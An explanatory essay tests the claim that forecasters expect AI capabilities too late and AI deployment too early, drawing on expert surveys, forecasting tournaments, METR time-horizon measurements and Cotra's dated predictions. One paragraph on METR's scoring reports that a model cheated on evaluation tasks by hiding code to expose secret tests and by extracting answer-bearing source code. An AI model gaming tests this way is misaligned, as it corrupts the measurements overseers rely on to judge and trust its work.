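# Do AI capabilities arrive earlier than forecast, and AI deployment later?

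## The claim, and how to tell whether a forecast came early or late

AI forecasts are estimates of when artificial intelligence (AI) systems will reach particular levels of ability and when people will use them. They come from surveys of AI researchers, forecasting tournaments, prediction markets and written scenarios, and they cover both capability and deployment milestones. A capability milestone is a technical result that at least one AI system must achieve once, such as a set score on a test or the proof of an open conjecture. A deployment milestone is a stated level of real-world use, such as a number of paying customers or a share of some kind of work.

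Many people who follow the field believe that forecasters expect capability milestones too late and deployment milestones too early. This is the asymmetry claim. Anyone who accepts it should adjust published forecasts by moving the date of a technical result earlier and the date of its widespread use later. Checking whether that adjustment is justified requires dated forecasts and a scoring method that treats both kinds of event alike.

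### Two versions of the claim

The podcast host Dwarkesh Patel (2025), in *Thoughts on AI progress (Dec 2025)*, wrote that AI models are becoming impressive about as fast as people with short timelines expect, but are becoming useful only as fast as people with long timelines expect. Timelines here are expected dates for AI that matches people at most work. A month later the forecasting researcher Ajeya Cotra, writing in Planned Obsolescence, described a "conventional wisdom that people underestimate benchmark progress and overestimate real-world utility". A benchmark is a fixed set of test problems with a scoring rule. Cotra mentioned this because her own forecasts for 2025 had overestimated benchmark progress and underestimated real-world utility.

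In Cotra's version, the same people make both mistakes, whereas Patel describes two camps that are each partly right. The short-timelines camp correctly predicts the pace of impressive results but expects usefulness too soon, while the long-timelines camp has the pace of usefulness about right. Taken literally, his sentence doesn't imply that anyone makes both mistakes. The long-timelines camp may not even underrate benchmark progress. Epoch AI, a research group that studies trends in AI, points out that people can hold long timelines because they think benchmarks are a poor guide to real work, and still expect scores to climb fast. In the forecasting survey that Epoch AI was analysing, respondents who expected machines to outdo people at every task by 2030 did make bolder benchmark forecasts than the rest, but the two groups were about equally accurate.

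Patel measures how "useful" AI is by its revenue, which he puts about four orders of magnitude below what firms would pay for AI systems that could really replace knowledge workers. He attributes the gap to missing abilities, above all the ability to learn on the job, and rejects the common explanation that new technology takes a long time to spread. On that view, AI is used less than expected because it lacks capabilities that benchmarks don't measure. Someone who thinks the models are good enough and firms are slow to adopt them could accept the same pattern but explain it differently, so the first step is to check whether the pattern exists.

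For that purpose the claim breaks into three premises:

1. Forecasts of capability milestones run too late.
2. Forecasts of deployment milestones run too early.
3. The difference remains when the forecasters and the questions are comparable.

If forecasters predict dates that are too late for both capabilities and deployment, they simply underestimate AI, and if their dates are too early for both, they overestimate it. The forecasts must also be comparable, which is easier to overlook. Suppose that academics answering an anonymous survey expect theorem-proving too late, and that the head of a car company promises driverless taxis too early. The academics have little to gain from a bold date, while the executive has investors to impress, so their opposite errors might reflect who was speaking rather than any difference between capability and deployment. A clean test would have the same people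 answer questions about both on the same day, with the questions in the same form and covering a similar stretch of time.

### Question forms and error measures

Three types of forecasting question are common: when something will happen (a date question), whether it will happen by a given date (a deadline question), and what value some quantity will have on a given date (a level question). All three are officially settled once the outcome is known, which is called resolution, but they produce different kinds of error.

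In a made-up example, the best AI system scores 20% on a benchmark in January 2024. A forecaster expects the score to rise 15 points a year and reach 80% in January 2028. It actually rises 20 points a year and reaches 80% in January 2027, a year earlier than forecast.

| Form | Question | Forecast | Outcome | Error |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Date | When will a system first score 80%? | January 2028 | January 2027 | Timing error of −1 year |
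| Deadline | Will a system score 80% by the end of January 2027? | 25% likely | Yes | Brier score of 0.56 |
| Level | What will the top score be in January 2026? | 50% | 60% | Pace multiplier of 1.33 |

The timing error is the actual date minus the forecast date, so a negative number means that the event came early. The pace multiplier is actual progress divided by forecast progress over the same period, and a value below 1 means progress was slower than forecast. Here the score rose 40 points against an expected 30, so the multiplier is about 1.33. Each measure can be converted into the other if the forecaster has given the whole expected path of progress. This forecaster expected a score of 60% in September 2026, but it came in January, a timing error of −8 months. At a score of 80%, the same misjudged pace produces an error of a full year. Because timing errors grow with how far ahead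 a forecast looks, it is unfair to compare the error on a one-year forecast directly with the error on a ten-year one.

Deadline questions carry less information about timing. They are usually scored with the Brier score, which is the squared difference between the probability given and the outcome (1 for yes, 0 for no), averaged over all the questions. A perfect score is zero, and always answering 50% scores 0.25. Squaring removes the direction of the error, so a forecaster scores 0.56 both for giving 25% to something that happens and for giving 75% to something that does not. A bad average Brier score is therefore no evidence for the asymmetry claim. A count of surprises in each direction would be relevant evidence. If forecasters give 30% to each of ten capability deadlines, they expect about three to be met, and six would suggest that their forecasts were too late.

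A "median forecast" can be the middle answer in a group, or the date by which one person thinks an event has an even chance of having happened. Under the second meaning, about half of all events should arrive before a good forecaster's median dates, so one early arrival shows very little. The asymmetry claim holds only if clearly more than half of capability milestones come before their median dates and clearly more than half of deployment milestones come after theirs.

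Pace multipliers can also mislead, because they depend on how the predictions are averaged. The AI Futures Project's *Grading AI 2027's 2025 Predictions* (2026) applies the measure to *AI 2027*, a scenario with many dated, numerical predictions, and finds that progress in 2025 ran at roughly 65% of the scenario's pace. That figure averages over categories of prediction. Averaging the individual predictions instead gives 75%, and taking their median gives 84%, largely because seven of the fifteen concern computing power.

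The choice of starting point can matter more. The AI Digest survey that Epoch AI analysed asked 421 forecasters for the top score at the end of 2025 on SWE-bench Verified, a benchmark of 500 real software problems. The median forecast was 88% and the result was 80.9%. Measured from 55%, the best score when the survey opened, progress ran at 0.78 of the forecast pace. OpenAI's o3 model then raised the best score to 71.7%, and measured from there, progress ran at only 0.56 of the forecast pace. The survey's organisers didn't update the reference score until several weeks after release, so respondents were not all forecasting from the same starting score.

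Another difficulty is benchmark saturation, when scores are so close to a test's maximum that it no longer separates systems. The research organisation METR tries to avoid fixed ceilings by measuring a time horizon, which is the length of task, in human working time, that an AI system completes at a stated success rate. As *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* explains, METR estimates how long each task takes a human expert, fits a curve that predicts an AI agent's chance of success from that duration, and finds the duration at which the curve crosses 50% or 80%. In January 2026 the longest reported 50% horizon was 4 hours 49 minutes, for Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.5. This means METR's curve gives the model a 50% chance of completing programming tasks that would take an expert that long, though the model itself did not necessarily work for the same amount of time.

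Even this measure has an upper limit. METR (2026) enlarged its collection from 170 tasks to 228 and more than doubled the number that take people eight hours or longer, from 14 to 31. The next model, Claude Opus 4.6, still solved some of the hardest tasks, and the newsletter Understanding AI reported that METR's confidence interval for it ran from 5 to 66 hours. METR now marks any estimate above 16 hours as unreliable on its existing tasks. Cotra's median forecast for the end of 2026 was 24 hours, which METR could not have scored with the tasks it had when she made the forecast. Once models reach a test's limit, the test can show that a forecast was too low but not by how much, so we can't measure the size of the errors that the first premise predicts.

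### A long lag is not a forecasting error

New technology usually spreads some time after it first works, and that delay is not in itself a forecasting error. If everyone predicted that use would follow capability by five years, and it did, there is no asymmetry.

The relation between the two is simple arithmetic. Call the time from capability to deployment the lag. Then:

actual lag − forecast lag = deployment timing error − capability timing error

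If capabilities arrive earlier than forecast and deployment later, the lag between them must be longer than predicted, but a longer lag alone doesn't show that both happened. Suppose forecasters expect a capability in 2026 and its widespread use in 2031. If these come in 2024 and 2029, both are two years early and the lag is the five years predicted. If they come in 2024 and 2031, the lag is two years longer than predicted, but only because the capability came early, since its widespread use came on time. Dates of 2024 and 2033 would fit the whole claim, because the capability would be two years early and its widespread use two years late.

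Much informal evidence about deployment lacks a forecast to compare it with. An observer sees a striking demonstration, finds few people using the technology a few years later, and concludes that deployment disappointed. That conclusion holds only if somebody had predicted more use. Patel comes close to supplying such a prediction when he writes that, had anyone shown him Google's Gemini 3 model in 2020, he would have been certain that it could automate half of knowledge work. His admission is useful because it directly concerns the lag, meaning how much use would follow from a given capability. But he is recalling five years later what he would have said, and he gives no date for the automation and wrote nothing down at the time.

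### Hard cases

The distinction between capability and deployment is clear for a theorem or a customer count, but several of the events forecasters care about most are harder to classify.

A driverless taxi with remote human helpers can be hard to score. Waymo, Alphabet's self-driving company, carries paying passengers with nobody at the wheel, but its staff can advise a car remotely when it meets something it cannot handle. The helpers don't affect whether the service meets a deployment milestone such as "paid rides in ten cities", but they may decide whether it meets a capability milestone, because it satisfies "no person in the vehicle" and fails "no human assistance". A prediction of "self-driving taxis by 2020" does not specify which is meant, and a scorer who afterwards picks the stricter reading will date the arrival later than one who picks the looser one. It is better to score the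 rides and the autonomy separately, and to treat the number of helpers per car as a measure of what the technology still lacks.

Company revenue counts as deployment because somebody has to buy the product, but it combines the number of customers with the price and how heavily each customer uses it. Small differences in definition also have large effects. The AI Digest survey asked for annualised revenue, meaning December's revenue multiplied by twelve. Cotra's forecast of about $17 billion was very near the three companies' total for the calendar year but far below the annualised figure of about $30 billion. From the survey's starting figure of $4.7 billion, the median respondent expected $16 billion and the outcome was $30.4 billion. Measured in dollars gained, the pace multiplier is 2.3. Doublings are a more natural unit for something that grows by multiples, and revenue doubled 2.7 times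 against a forecast of 1.8, which gives a multiplier of 1.5. On both scales, revenue, the measure Patel chose, grew faster than forecast, which runs against the second premise.

Measured gains in programmer productivity fit neither category well, because they depend not only on what the model can do but also on who uses it, for what, and with how much practice. METR ran an experiment with experienced open-source developers between February and June 2025 and found that AI tools made them about 20% slower, although they had expected to work faster. A larger experiment began that August, but METR (2026) judged its data unreliable, mainly because a growing number of developers declined to take part rather than work without AI. Their refusal is decent evidence of adoption, but it makes the benefit hard to measure, because the people who gain most from the tools are probably the most likely to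 stay away. Measurement problems also affect forecast scores. The AI Futures Project graded the speed-up of AI research as behind its scenario's pace mainly because it had lowered its estimate of the speed-up at the start of 2025, so the grade reflects the revised baseline more than what happened during the following year.

AI companies also rate the risks of their own models. Under its 2023 preparedness framework, OpenAI rated four areas of danger on a scale from low to critical. The median respondent to the AI Digest survey gave a 30% chance that the rating for chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear risks would rise from medium to high during 2025, and it did. Judging by the respondents' reasons, which Epoch AI reviewed, most of the error seems to have come from underrating how much a model could help a person with only basic training, but some respondents also expected OpenAI to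 play down bad news. They were therefore forecasting the company's candour as well as a capability. OpenAI also controls the scale. It dropped persuasion from the framework in April 2025, and the survey's question about persuasion was never resolved. A raised rating is best treated as a capability milestone that also depends on a management decision. That decision will often delay the rating, although a cautious company may raise it before anyone has demonstrated the danger.

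Some capabilities go undemonstrated because nobody bothers. In January 2026 Cotra gave an 80% chance that by the end of the year an AI system would be able to organise a child's birthday party for about twenty guests, from finding a date to ordering the cake. In August, in Planned Obsolescence's *hurtling through 2026* (2026), she thought that every component existed but could find no documented case. Agents may have been unable to do it, or they may have needed more setup and computing cost than a birthday party is worth. She marked the result as unclear. If a scorer requires a public demonstration, a milestone like this comes late for reasons that look a lot like slow deployment.

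### How wording moves a forecast

The longest-running survey of AI researchers is meant to exclude adoption from its questions. AI Impacts' *2016 Expert Survey on Progress in AI* (2016) told respondents to count a task as "feasible" if "one of the best resourced labs could implement it" within a year of choosing to, whether or not any lab would choose to. This standard is looser than requiring a working system, so a task can meet it months before the first demonstration, or years before if no lab is interested. Anyone who scores the 2016 forecasts against first demonstrations will therefore tend to date the events too late and understate how early they came.

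The same survey shows how strongly wording can affect an AI forecast. Its organisers asked most respondents about high-level machine intelligence, the point at which "unaided machines can accomplish every task better and more cheaply than human workers". They asked a smaller group about full automation of labour, the point at which machines could do the same for every occupation. An occupation is made up of tasks, so machines that can do every task can presumably do every job. Yet *When Will AI Exceed Human Performance?* (Grace, Salvatier and colleagues, 2017) reported an even chance of high-level machine intelligence within 45 years and of full automation only within 122. Those figures come from fitting a curve to each respondent's answers and averaging the curves, but the plain medians also differ widely, at 40 years and 90. When respondents were asked for the probability within twenty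 years, the median answers were 10% for all tasks and 0.01% for all jobs.

That last comparison uses a second way of asking the question. Half of the respondents named the year by which an event would reach a given probability, and the other half gave the probability of the event by a given year. Logically, both versions should produce the same probability curve, but the second consistently produces later forecasts. In 2016 the first group gave machine intelligence a 50% chance of arriving within 40 years, while the second gave it 30%. Nobody knows which version is more accurate, so the researchers average them.

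The gap between tasks and jobs has persisted through every published wave of the survey. The latest wave, in October 2023, surveyed 2,778 researchers. *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI*, by Grace, Sandkühler and colleagues, reports its results and was published in a journal in October 2025.

| Survey | Even chance of high-level machine intelligence | Even chance of full automation of labour | Gap |
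|---|---|---|---|
| 2016 | 2061 | 2136 | 75 years |
| 2022 | 2060 | 2164 | 104 years |
| 2023 | 2047 | 2116 | 69 years |

AI Impacts' *FAQ* on the survey's methods lists a 2024 wave as well, with results still to come as of October 2025.

The researchers do not know what causes the gap. Only the question about tasks told respondents to assume that science would continue without major disruption. The question about jobs came after a series on particular occupations, including surgeon and AI researcher, and thinking through hard examples may lead people to give later dates. In an earlier version of the paper, *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI*, Grace, Stewart and colleagues (2024) suggested another possibility, that some respondents may have taken full automation to mean that employers had adopted the machines, despite the instruction "Think feasibility, not adoption". If so, part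 of the 69 years is a predicted lag between capability and use. That would show that these respondents expected deployment to be slow, which would count against the idea that experts habitually expect it too soon.

Whether an event counts as earlier or later than forecast depends on which survey answer it is scored against. If machines became able to do every task, and therefore every job, in 2080, that would be 33 years later than the 2023 survey's forecast for machine intelligence but 36 years earlier than its forecast for full automation. In *How should we analyse survey forecasts of AI timelines?*, Tom Adamczewski (2024) pooled the answers to the two questions, took medians across respondents, and got 2073, which would make the event seven years late. He also found that the earlier date, for tasks, circulates far more widely than the later one. Readers who know only the earlier date will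 think the surveyed researchers expect automation sooner than their answers as a whole suggest.

Later accounts of a survey can also get its definitions wrong. *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* (2026), a review of the field, cites the 69-year gap as a warning about wording, but describes machine intelligence as the ability to carry out "most human professions at least as well as a typical human". That definition comes from an older survey, and the 2016 organisers had deliberately replaced it with a more demanding one.

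Newer surveys define the milestone differently again. In the Forecasting Research Institute's *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines*, from 2026, the median expert put artificial general intelligence at 2050, assuming that it arrives this century. The institute's definition differs from the one behind the 2023 survey's similar date of 2047. It leaves out physical work and allows the system to cost up to five times as much as human labour, both of which make the milestone easier to reach. It also requires that the system be commercially available, so the date depends on when a company decides to sell it.

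## Capability forecasts that AI beat

The strongest evidence that AI capabilities arrive earlier than forecast comes from the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament, which the Forecasting Research Institute ran from June to October 2022. Its 169 participants forecast questions about AI, climate change, nuclear war and pandemics. According to *Results from the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament*, 80 of them were superforecasters, people with a record of accurate predictions in earlier tournaments, and 89 were experts. The tournament had four stages, and its rules rewarded both accurate forecasts and arguments that made other people's forecasts more accurate. Participants last changed their forecasts on 31 October, a month before OpenAI released ChatGPT.

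By the middle of 2025, 38 of the tournament's 172 questions had known outcomes. Four of these concerned AI performance on well-known tests. Three of the tests were MATH (competition problems for school students), MMLU (multiple-choice questions on 57 subjects) and QuALITY (reading comprehension questions on long passages). The fourth was the International Mathematical Olympiad, a yearly contest for top school-age mathematicians, where AI systems reached gold-medal standard in July 2025. The Forecasting Research Institute's *What did forecasters get right and wrong* gives the probabilities that the two groups had assigned to what happened.

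| Outcome | Superforecasters | Domain experts |
|---|---|---|
| Score reached on MATH | 9.3% | 21.4% |
| Score reached on MMLU | 7.2% | 25% |
| Score reached on QuALITY | 20.1% | 43.5% |
| Olympiad gold by July 2025 | 2.3% | 8.6% |
| Average | 9.7% | 24.6% |

The first three rows concern scores, so their percentages are most naturally read as the chance of a score at least as high as the one reached. On that reading, unbiased forecasters would average about 50% over many such questions, since half of all results would beat their median. The experts' 43.5% for QuALITY therefore means the score was only slightly higher than they expected. The superforecasters' figures are all far below 50%, and on the Olympiad they gave odds of more than forty to one against a score as high as the one reached.

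These four questions are a small sample, and progress in language models drove the results of all four, so they are closer to one large surprise than to four separate ones. Still, the error seems specific to AI. Across all 38 questions, superforecasters and experts were about equally accurate, and both did far better than a sample of educated members of the public. Individual forecasters did not beat a simple rule that extends the current trend, but the Forecasting Research Institute attributes this partly to the many questions about slow-moving quantities. More of the tournament's AI questions resolve in 2030. One asks whether the philosopher Nick Bostrom will affirm by then that artificial general intelligence exists. Superforecasters gave this a 1% chance, and experts gave it 9%.

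### Climate technology in the same tournament

By contrast, the participants overestimated progress in climate technology. Producing a kilogram of hydrogen with renewable electricity cost $7.50 in 2024, while the median superforecaster had expected $4.50 and the median expert $3.50. Plants that remove carbon dioxide directly from the air captured 10,000 tonnes that year, compared with median forecasts of 320,000 tonnes from superforecasters and 600,000 from experts.

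This resembles the asymmetry claim, since test scores arrived earlier than forecast and industrial plants later. The comparison is also better controlled than most, because the forecasts come from one tournament, with the same incentives, over the same few months. But none of this measures the use of AI. Carbon capture needs land, machinery, energy and somebody willing to pay for a product with few natural buyers, whereas a company can offer a new language model to millions of people online. Forecasters could therefore be badly wrong about carbon capture and still predict AI deployment quite accurately.

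Experts expected faster progress than superforecasters on both AI and climate, which made their forecasts more accurate on AI and less accurate on climate. This suggests a simpler explanation for the errors than a special tendency to misjudge deployment. Each group may have had a general sense of how fast technology moves, and AI moved faster than that while hydrogen and carbon capture moved more slowly.

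### A warning from 2021

The tournament's forecasters had a recent precedent to learn from. In 2021 Jacob Steinhardt, a machine-learning researcher at the University of California, Berkeley, set up a contest with cash prizes for forecasting AI performance on four benchmarks, including MATH and MMLU. *AI Forecasting: One Year In* (2022) reports the results for the first forecast date, 30 June 2022. Forecasters had expected the best MATH score to be about 13%, but it was about 50%. They had expected about 57% on MMLU, where the best score was about 68%. Steinhardt himself had expected lower scores than the forecasters did.

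Two of the four results fell outside the forecasters' 90% ranges. Only the robustness result fell short of the forecast. The robustness test measures how well an image classifier labels pictures altered to fool it.

The MATH result also depended on the date of a single publication. Google announced the 50% score in the last days of June, just before the deadline, and the best earlier published score was about 7%. If Google had waited until July, the forecast of 13% would have been too high. Because scores can jump like this, a single question about the score on a given date is a noisy measure of whether forecasters expect too little progress. But most of the 2022 tournament took place after Google's announcement, so its participants could have known about the jump, and they still expected too little progress.

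### Time horizons in 2026

Forecasters did not keep making the same error every year. Ajeya Cotra, who had expected too much of benchmarks in 2025, published new forecasts on 14 January 2026. One was for METR's 50% time horizon on software tasks, where the record was then about five hours. According to Planned Obsolescence, horizons had doubled a little less than twice a year since 2019, which pointed to just under 20 hours by the end of 2026. Recent doublings might have been quicker, so she raised her median to 24 hours. Her 20th percentile was around 15 hours and her 80th around 40.

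In *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)*, published on 5 March, Cotra (2026) called these forecasts much too conservative. Anthropic had released Claude Opus 4.6 only two and a half months after the previous record holder, and METR estimated the new model's time horizon at about 12 hours. That was already more than half of the growth she had forecast for the year, measured in doublings.

The estimate alone was inconclusive because its wide confidence interval reached down almost to the old record. Cotra, who by then worked at METR, put more weight on individual tasks. The test collection included 19 software engineering tasks that would take a person more than eight hours. Opus 4.6 solved 14 of them at least some of the time and four reliably. Elsewhere, AI agents had written a web browser and a C compiler, precisely specified jobs that would take one person weeks or months. She no longer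 found it plausible that agents would still fail half of all 24-hour tasks after ten more months of progress. Her new guess for December was over 100 hours.

A much larger group made a similar forecast that spring, in the Forecasting Research Institute's monthly survey, the Longitudinal Expert AI Panel (LEAP). The panel began with 339 experts, including highly cited AI scientists, economists, technical staff at AI companies and policy specialists (Murphy, Rosenberg and colleagues, 2025, *The Longitudinal Expert AI Panel*). It also surveys superforecasters and members of the public. Between 20 April and 11 May 2026, the panel forecast the longest 80% time horizon that any model would reach by the end of the year. The record was 1.5 hours when the survey opened. The median expert forecast 3.4 hours, the median superforecaster 3.5 and the median member of the public 3.

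On 8 May, while the survey was still open, METR published a figure of 3 hours 6 minutes for an early version of Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview. The Forecasting Research Institute noted that this was close to the expert and superforecaster medians, with more than seven months of the year left. Measured in doublings, almost nine tenths of the growth that the median expert expected by December had occurred in under three weeks.

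Some of that surprise probably arose because the panel underestimated what AI could already do, as well as how fast it would improve. METR warns that long gaps can separate the start of a measurement from its publication, and that its list is not a complete record of the most capable models, so the 1.5-hour record in April may have been out of date. Both errors have the same effect on a policymaker who relies on such forecasts, but better reporting could fix the underestimate of current capabilities.

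METR published its most recent results, which cover public models, on 20 November in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026). According to The Information's account, relayed in *AI Can Now Finish a Week's Worth of Human Work* (Faisal, 2026), recent models, including OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra, can finish tasks that take a person about a working week, and the length of task they can finish still doubles roughly every 3.6 months. If a working week means 40 hours, the result is well above Cotra's January median and level with her 80th percentile.

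The LEAP panel also forecast when the 80% horizon would reach eight hours. The median forecasts were 2028 for superforecasters, 2030 for experts and 2037 for the public. If the horizon kept doubling every 3.6 months, the same rate as above, it would have gone from 3 hours 6 minutes in May to more than eight hours in October 2026. This rough extrapolation assumes that the 80% horizon grows as fast as the 50% one, which METR has found to be about right so far.

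### Why the longest horizons are so uncertain

In simplified notation, the curve that METR fits to an agent's results is:

chance of success = 1 / (1 + (t / h)^k)

Here t is the time a human expert needs for the task, h is the 50% horizon, the task length at which the agent succeeds half the time, and k sets how steeply the agent's chance of success falls as tasks get longer. To estimate h well, METR needs some tasks that the agent usually solves and some that it usually fails. Strong models now solve most of the long tasks in the collection, so the estimate of h depends on a few failures and may exceed the length of the longest task tested.

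With so few failures, the horizon estimate depends very heavily on how they are scored. METR (2026) encountered this problem in June with OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol, which cheated more often than any other public model METR had evaluated in the same setup. It once hid code in its intermediate submissions to reveal a task's secret tests, and another time extracted source code that contained the expected answer. METR normally counts cheating as failure, which gave a horizon of 11.3 hours (confidence interval 5 to 40). Excluding the attempts where the model cheated gave 71 hours (13 to 11,400), and counting them as successes gave more than 270 hours. METR regards none of these as a robust measurement. The lowest estimate is less than half of Cotra's January median, and the highest is more than ten times that median.

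The statistical model also matters more. In March METR (2026) corrected a mistake in how it fitted the curve, which lowered recent models' 50% horizons by up to 20% but had less effect on older ones. Fithian (2026), in *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, questioned the assumption that a task's difficulty for an AI rises linearly with the logarithm of the time it takes humans. He refitted the data for 228 tasks and 26 AI systems with a more flexible curve and found that tasks of between 2 and 30 minutes are nearly equally hard for AI systems. Going from 3 minutes to 30 was therefore much easier than going from 30 minutes to 5 hours, although both multiply the horizon by ten and so count as equal progress when the trend is extended by counting doublings.

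Human completion times are uncertain too, especially for long tasks, where METR sometimes has to rely on an expert's guess. In a November reanalysis, *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend*, the blogger ErnestScribbler (2026) calculated that a systematic error as large as the normal variation between people would move horizons by a factor of 2.3 in either direction. But doubling times changed by less than 10% in every version of the analysis. If METR's human times are all too long or too short, the January starting point and the latest result are wrong by the same factor, so growth since then still exceeded Cotra's forecast.

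Longer tasks may not solve the problem, because very long tasks may differ in kind from shorter ones. Cotra pointed out that several people can't usefully split the work of fixing one small bug, while a project lasting months is largely a collection of shorter jobs. An agent that can reliably do two weeks' work might therefore manage much larger projects by dividing them up, and its measured horizon would rise sharply without a matching rise in underlying skill. She doubts this would fully work, because dividing a six-month project cleanly might itself take two months.

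In *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, Ramez Naam (2026) argues that these horizons greatly exaggerate what AI can do in practice. He compared them with data that OpenAI and Google released about AI's performance on their internal work. Using a broader index of AI ability, he reconstructed METR's 80% horizon, the length of task at which AI has an 80% chance of success, and got 26.7 hours for 1 September. That is 133 times OpenAI's central estimate of about 12 minutes for work inside the company. When he compared the same models on both measures, the gap was smaller, but still 33-fold for OpenAI and 41-fold for Google.

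METR agrees that its tasks are unusually clean, in that each is self-contained, has clear instructions and has an answer that a computer can check. Naam's figures are a good reason not to treat a one-week horizon as the ability to replace an employee for a week. But the forecasts were still too low, because Cotra and the LEAP panel were predicting METR's measure. Naam's reconstructed 26.7 hours is nearly eight times what the median expert expected on that measure by December.

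### Ten predictions across five fields

Cotra's January forecasts also covered abilities that no standard benchmark measures. In each of five fields, she named one task she thought AI had about an 80% chance of managing by the end of 2026 and a harder one with about a 20% chance. In August she published a review of these forecasts in Planned Obsolescence.

| Field | 80% task | Status | 20% task | Status |
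|---|---|---|---|---|
| Playing games | Play Pokémon as well as a typical ten-year-old | Done | Match a practised top player at *Slay the Spire 2* | Not done |
| Logistics | Organise a child's birthday party | Unclear | Organise a wedding for 100 guests | Not done |
| Video | Make a coherent four-minute film | Close | Make a film of over ten minutes at festival standard | Not done |
| Designing games | Make a simple two-hour visual novel | Probably done | Make an excellent text adventure or visual novel | Not done |
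| Mathematics | Solve the hardest problem in the 2026 Olympiad | Done | Write a paper fit for a top journal or conference | Ambiguous |

Mathematics was furthest ahead of forecast. Several AI systems earned perfect scores at the Olympiad in July, a year after every system had failed the hardest problem. That summer, AI agents also settled more than a dozen open research questions with computer-checked proofs or counterexamples. Cotra thought that AI had beaten the journal-paper prediction "in spirit", and marked it as ambiguous only because several people doubted that agents could explain their results well enough to write the paper unaided.

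She judged the two game fields slightly ahead of her expectations, and logistics and video roughly on track. A wedding seemed far off to her, because she expected agents' weaknesses in reliability and judgment to matter most in a real project of that size. This pattern is in the direction of the asymmetry claim, which would predict AI to solve checkable problems soonest and take longer with messy arrangements, but the messy tasks were still on schedule. Her errors across the five fields ranged from none to a large underestimate, and no field was clearly behind.

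Cotra thought that AI was reaching her milestones 30% to 50% faster than she had predicted. A simple count of successes is less conclusive. She gave five tasks an 80% chance of success and five a 20% chance, which implies five successes by the end of December, or about three by mid-August if they were spread evenly over the year. The table contains two clear successes and three possible ones, so the count could be below or above her forecast. Her estimate depends on how close the unfinished tasks looked, and she relied heavily on two AI models to help judge them. She had also chosen the tasks partly because they were easy to specify, which tends to favour AI.

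### The Riemann hypothesis

In 2025, LEAP asked its panel about a far more demanding mathematical milestone. The panel estimated the probability that AI would "solve or substantially assist in solving" an unsolved Millennium Prize Problem by 2027, 2030 and 2040. The Clay Mathematics Institute named seven of these problems in 2000, and mathematicians had solved only one by 2025, so forecasters had very little to extrapolate from. A participant interviewed in the Forecasting Research Institute's *A Professional Superforecaster Walks Us Through His AI Progress Forecasts* nevertheless said that the question "didn't feel harder to forecast" than the others.

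The median expert gave 60% by 2040, according to Murphy and colleagues. A quarter of the experts gave 81% or more, and another quarter gave 30% or less. For 2030, the median was 20%, according to Victoria Bazir's summary of the results.

On 20 November 2026 Levent Alpöge, a mathematician at Anthropic, released a proof of the Riemann hypothesis, an 1859 conjecture about the distribution of prime numbers and one of the seven problems. He had found it with the company's AI, Claude, as the newsletter Understanding AI reported that month in *An Anthropic mathematician just solved math's most famous problem*. The proof was written in Lean, a language that lets a computer check every step, and the Lean and Mathlib communities certified it as correct the next day in *Lean verification of the Riemann Hypothesis* (2026). Claude's contribution comfortably meets a standard of substantial assistance.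 Alpöge guided the approach until, in his words, "Claude far outpaced me near the finish line", as quoted in Zvi Mowshowitz's *Claude and Levent Alpöge Prove the Riemann Hypothesis* (2026).

The panel gave probabilities for fixed years, so its timing error can only be estimated. Linear interpolation between 20% at the end of 2030 and 60% at the end of 2040 puts the 50% point in mid-2038, more than eleven years after the proof. The proof also came before the earliest of the panel's three dates, for which the median probability cannot have been higher than the 20% given for 2030. A proof in 2030 would have been weak evidence of bias, since events with a 20% chance often happen. Because it came within about a year and a half of the forecast, the evidence is much stronger, but it is still one event.

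The verdict would change if the question were worded differently. The forecasting site Metaculus (2024) asks when an AI "operating independently" will settle a Millennium Prize Problem and have the result published in a peer-reviewed mathematics journal. The median answer from 17 forecasters was December 2035, with a 26.5% chance of a date before 2030. Alpöge's proof probably wouldn't count under that wording, even once a journal publishes it, because he guided the AI.

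## Capability forecasts that were accurate or too optimistic

In *Heuristic Problem Solving* (1958), Herbert Simon and Allen Newell, two founders of AI, made four predictions for the next ten years, which Simon had first presented in a speech on 14 November 1957. They expected computers to make mathematical discoveries by 1967. Their best-known prediction was that a digital computer would be world chess champion, unless the rules barred it from competing. IBM's Deep Blue beat the champion, Garry Kasparov, on 11 May 1997, by two games to one with three draws, according to HISTORY.com's *Deep Blue defeats Garry Kasparov in chess match* (2009). This was almost forty years after the speech, a timing error of about +29.5 years.

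Conversable Economist's *1957 when machines that think learn and create arrived* (2020) reprints the other three predictions, which are harder to score. One was that a computer would "discover and prove an important new mathematical theorem". No computer had done so by 1967, and how late the milestone came depends on how much human help a scorer allows. In 1976 a computer checked the many cases in a proof of the four-colour theorem, but mathematicians had devised the argument. Even when Claude proved the Riemann hypothesis, it did not discover the statement, which was a human conjecture.

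Simon and Newell also predicted that critics would find "considerable aesthetic value" in music written by a computer. This is vague enough that a lenient scorer could have counted it as correct almost at once, since Simon told his audience that a competent judge already found one computer's compositions aesthetically interesting. The fourth prediction, that most theories in psychology would take the form of computer programs or statements about them, was about how psychologists work, so it isn't a capability milestone.

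The predictions drew criticism immediately. In a reply published the same year, Simon and Newell (1958), in *Letter to the Editor*, summarised the mathematician Richard Bellman's view of them as "incorrect, irresponsible, and sensationalist". Forty years later, Simon told a colleague by email that he still regarded them as "a highly successful exercise in futurology" and would make them again for the same reasons (Rapaport and Simon (1998), in *citation needed for your prediction about chess*). His view is defensible if the aim was to name things computers would eventually do, but chess took four times as long as predicted.

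### Thirty-two tasks from 2016

One famous prediction is poor evidence of a general bias, because people may remember it for being wrong. The 2016 expert survey is more useful, since its organisers chose 32 narrow tasks in advance and published forecasts for all of them. For each task, some respondents estimated the number of years until it had a 10%, 50% and 90% chance of being feasible.

Patrick Levermore (2023) checked these forecasts six and a half years after the survey. The survey counted a task as "feasible" if a lab could achieve it within a year, so he compared what AI had publicly achieved by February 2023 with the experts' probabilities for five and a half years after the survey. He judged that AI had done 10 of the 32 tasks, with a 90% confidence range of 7 to 15. The experts' probabilities implied about 9.

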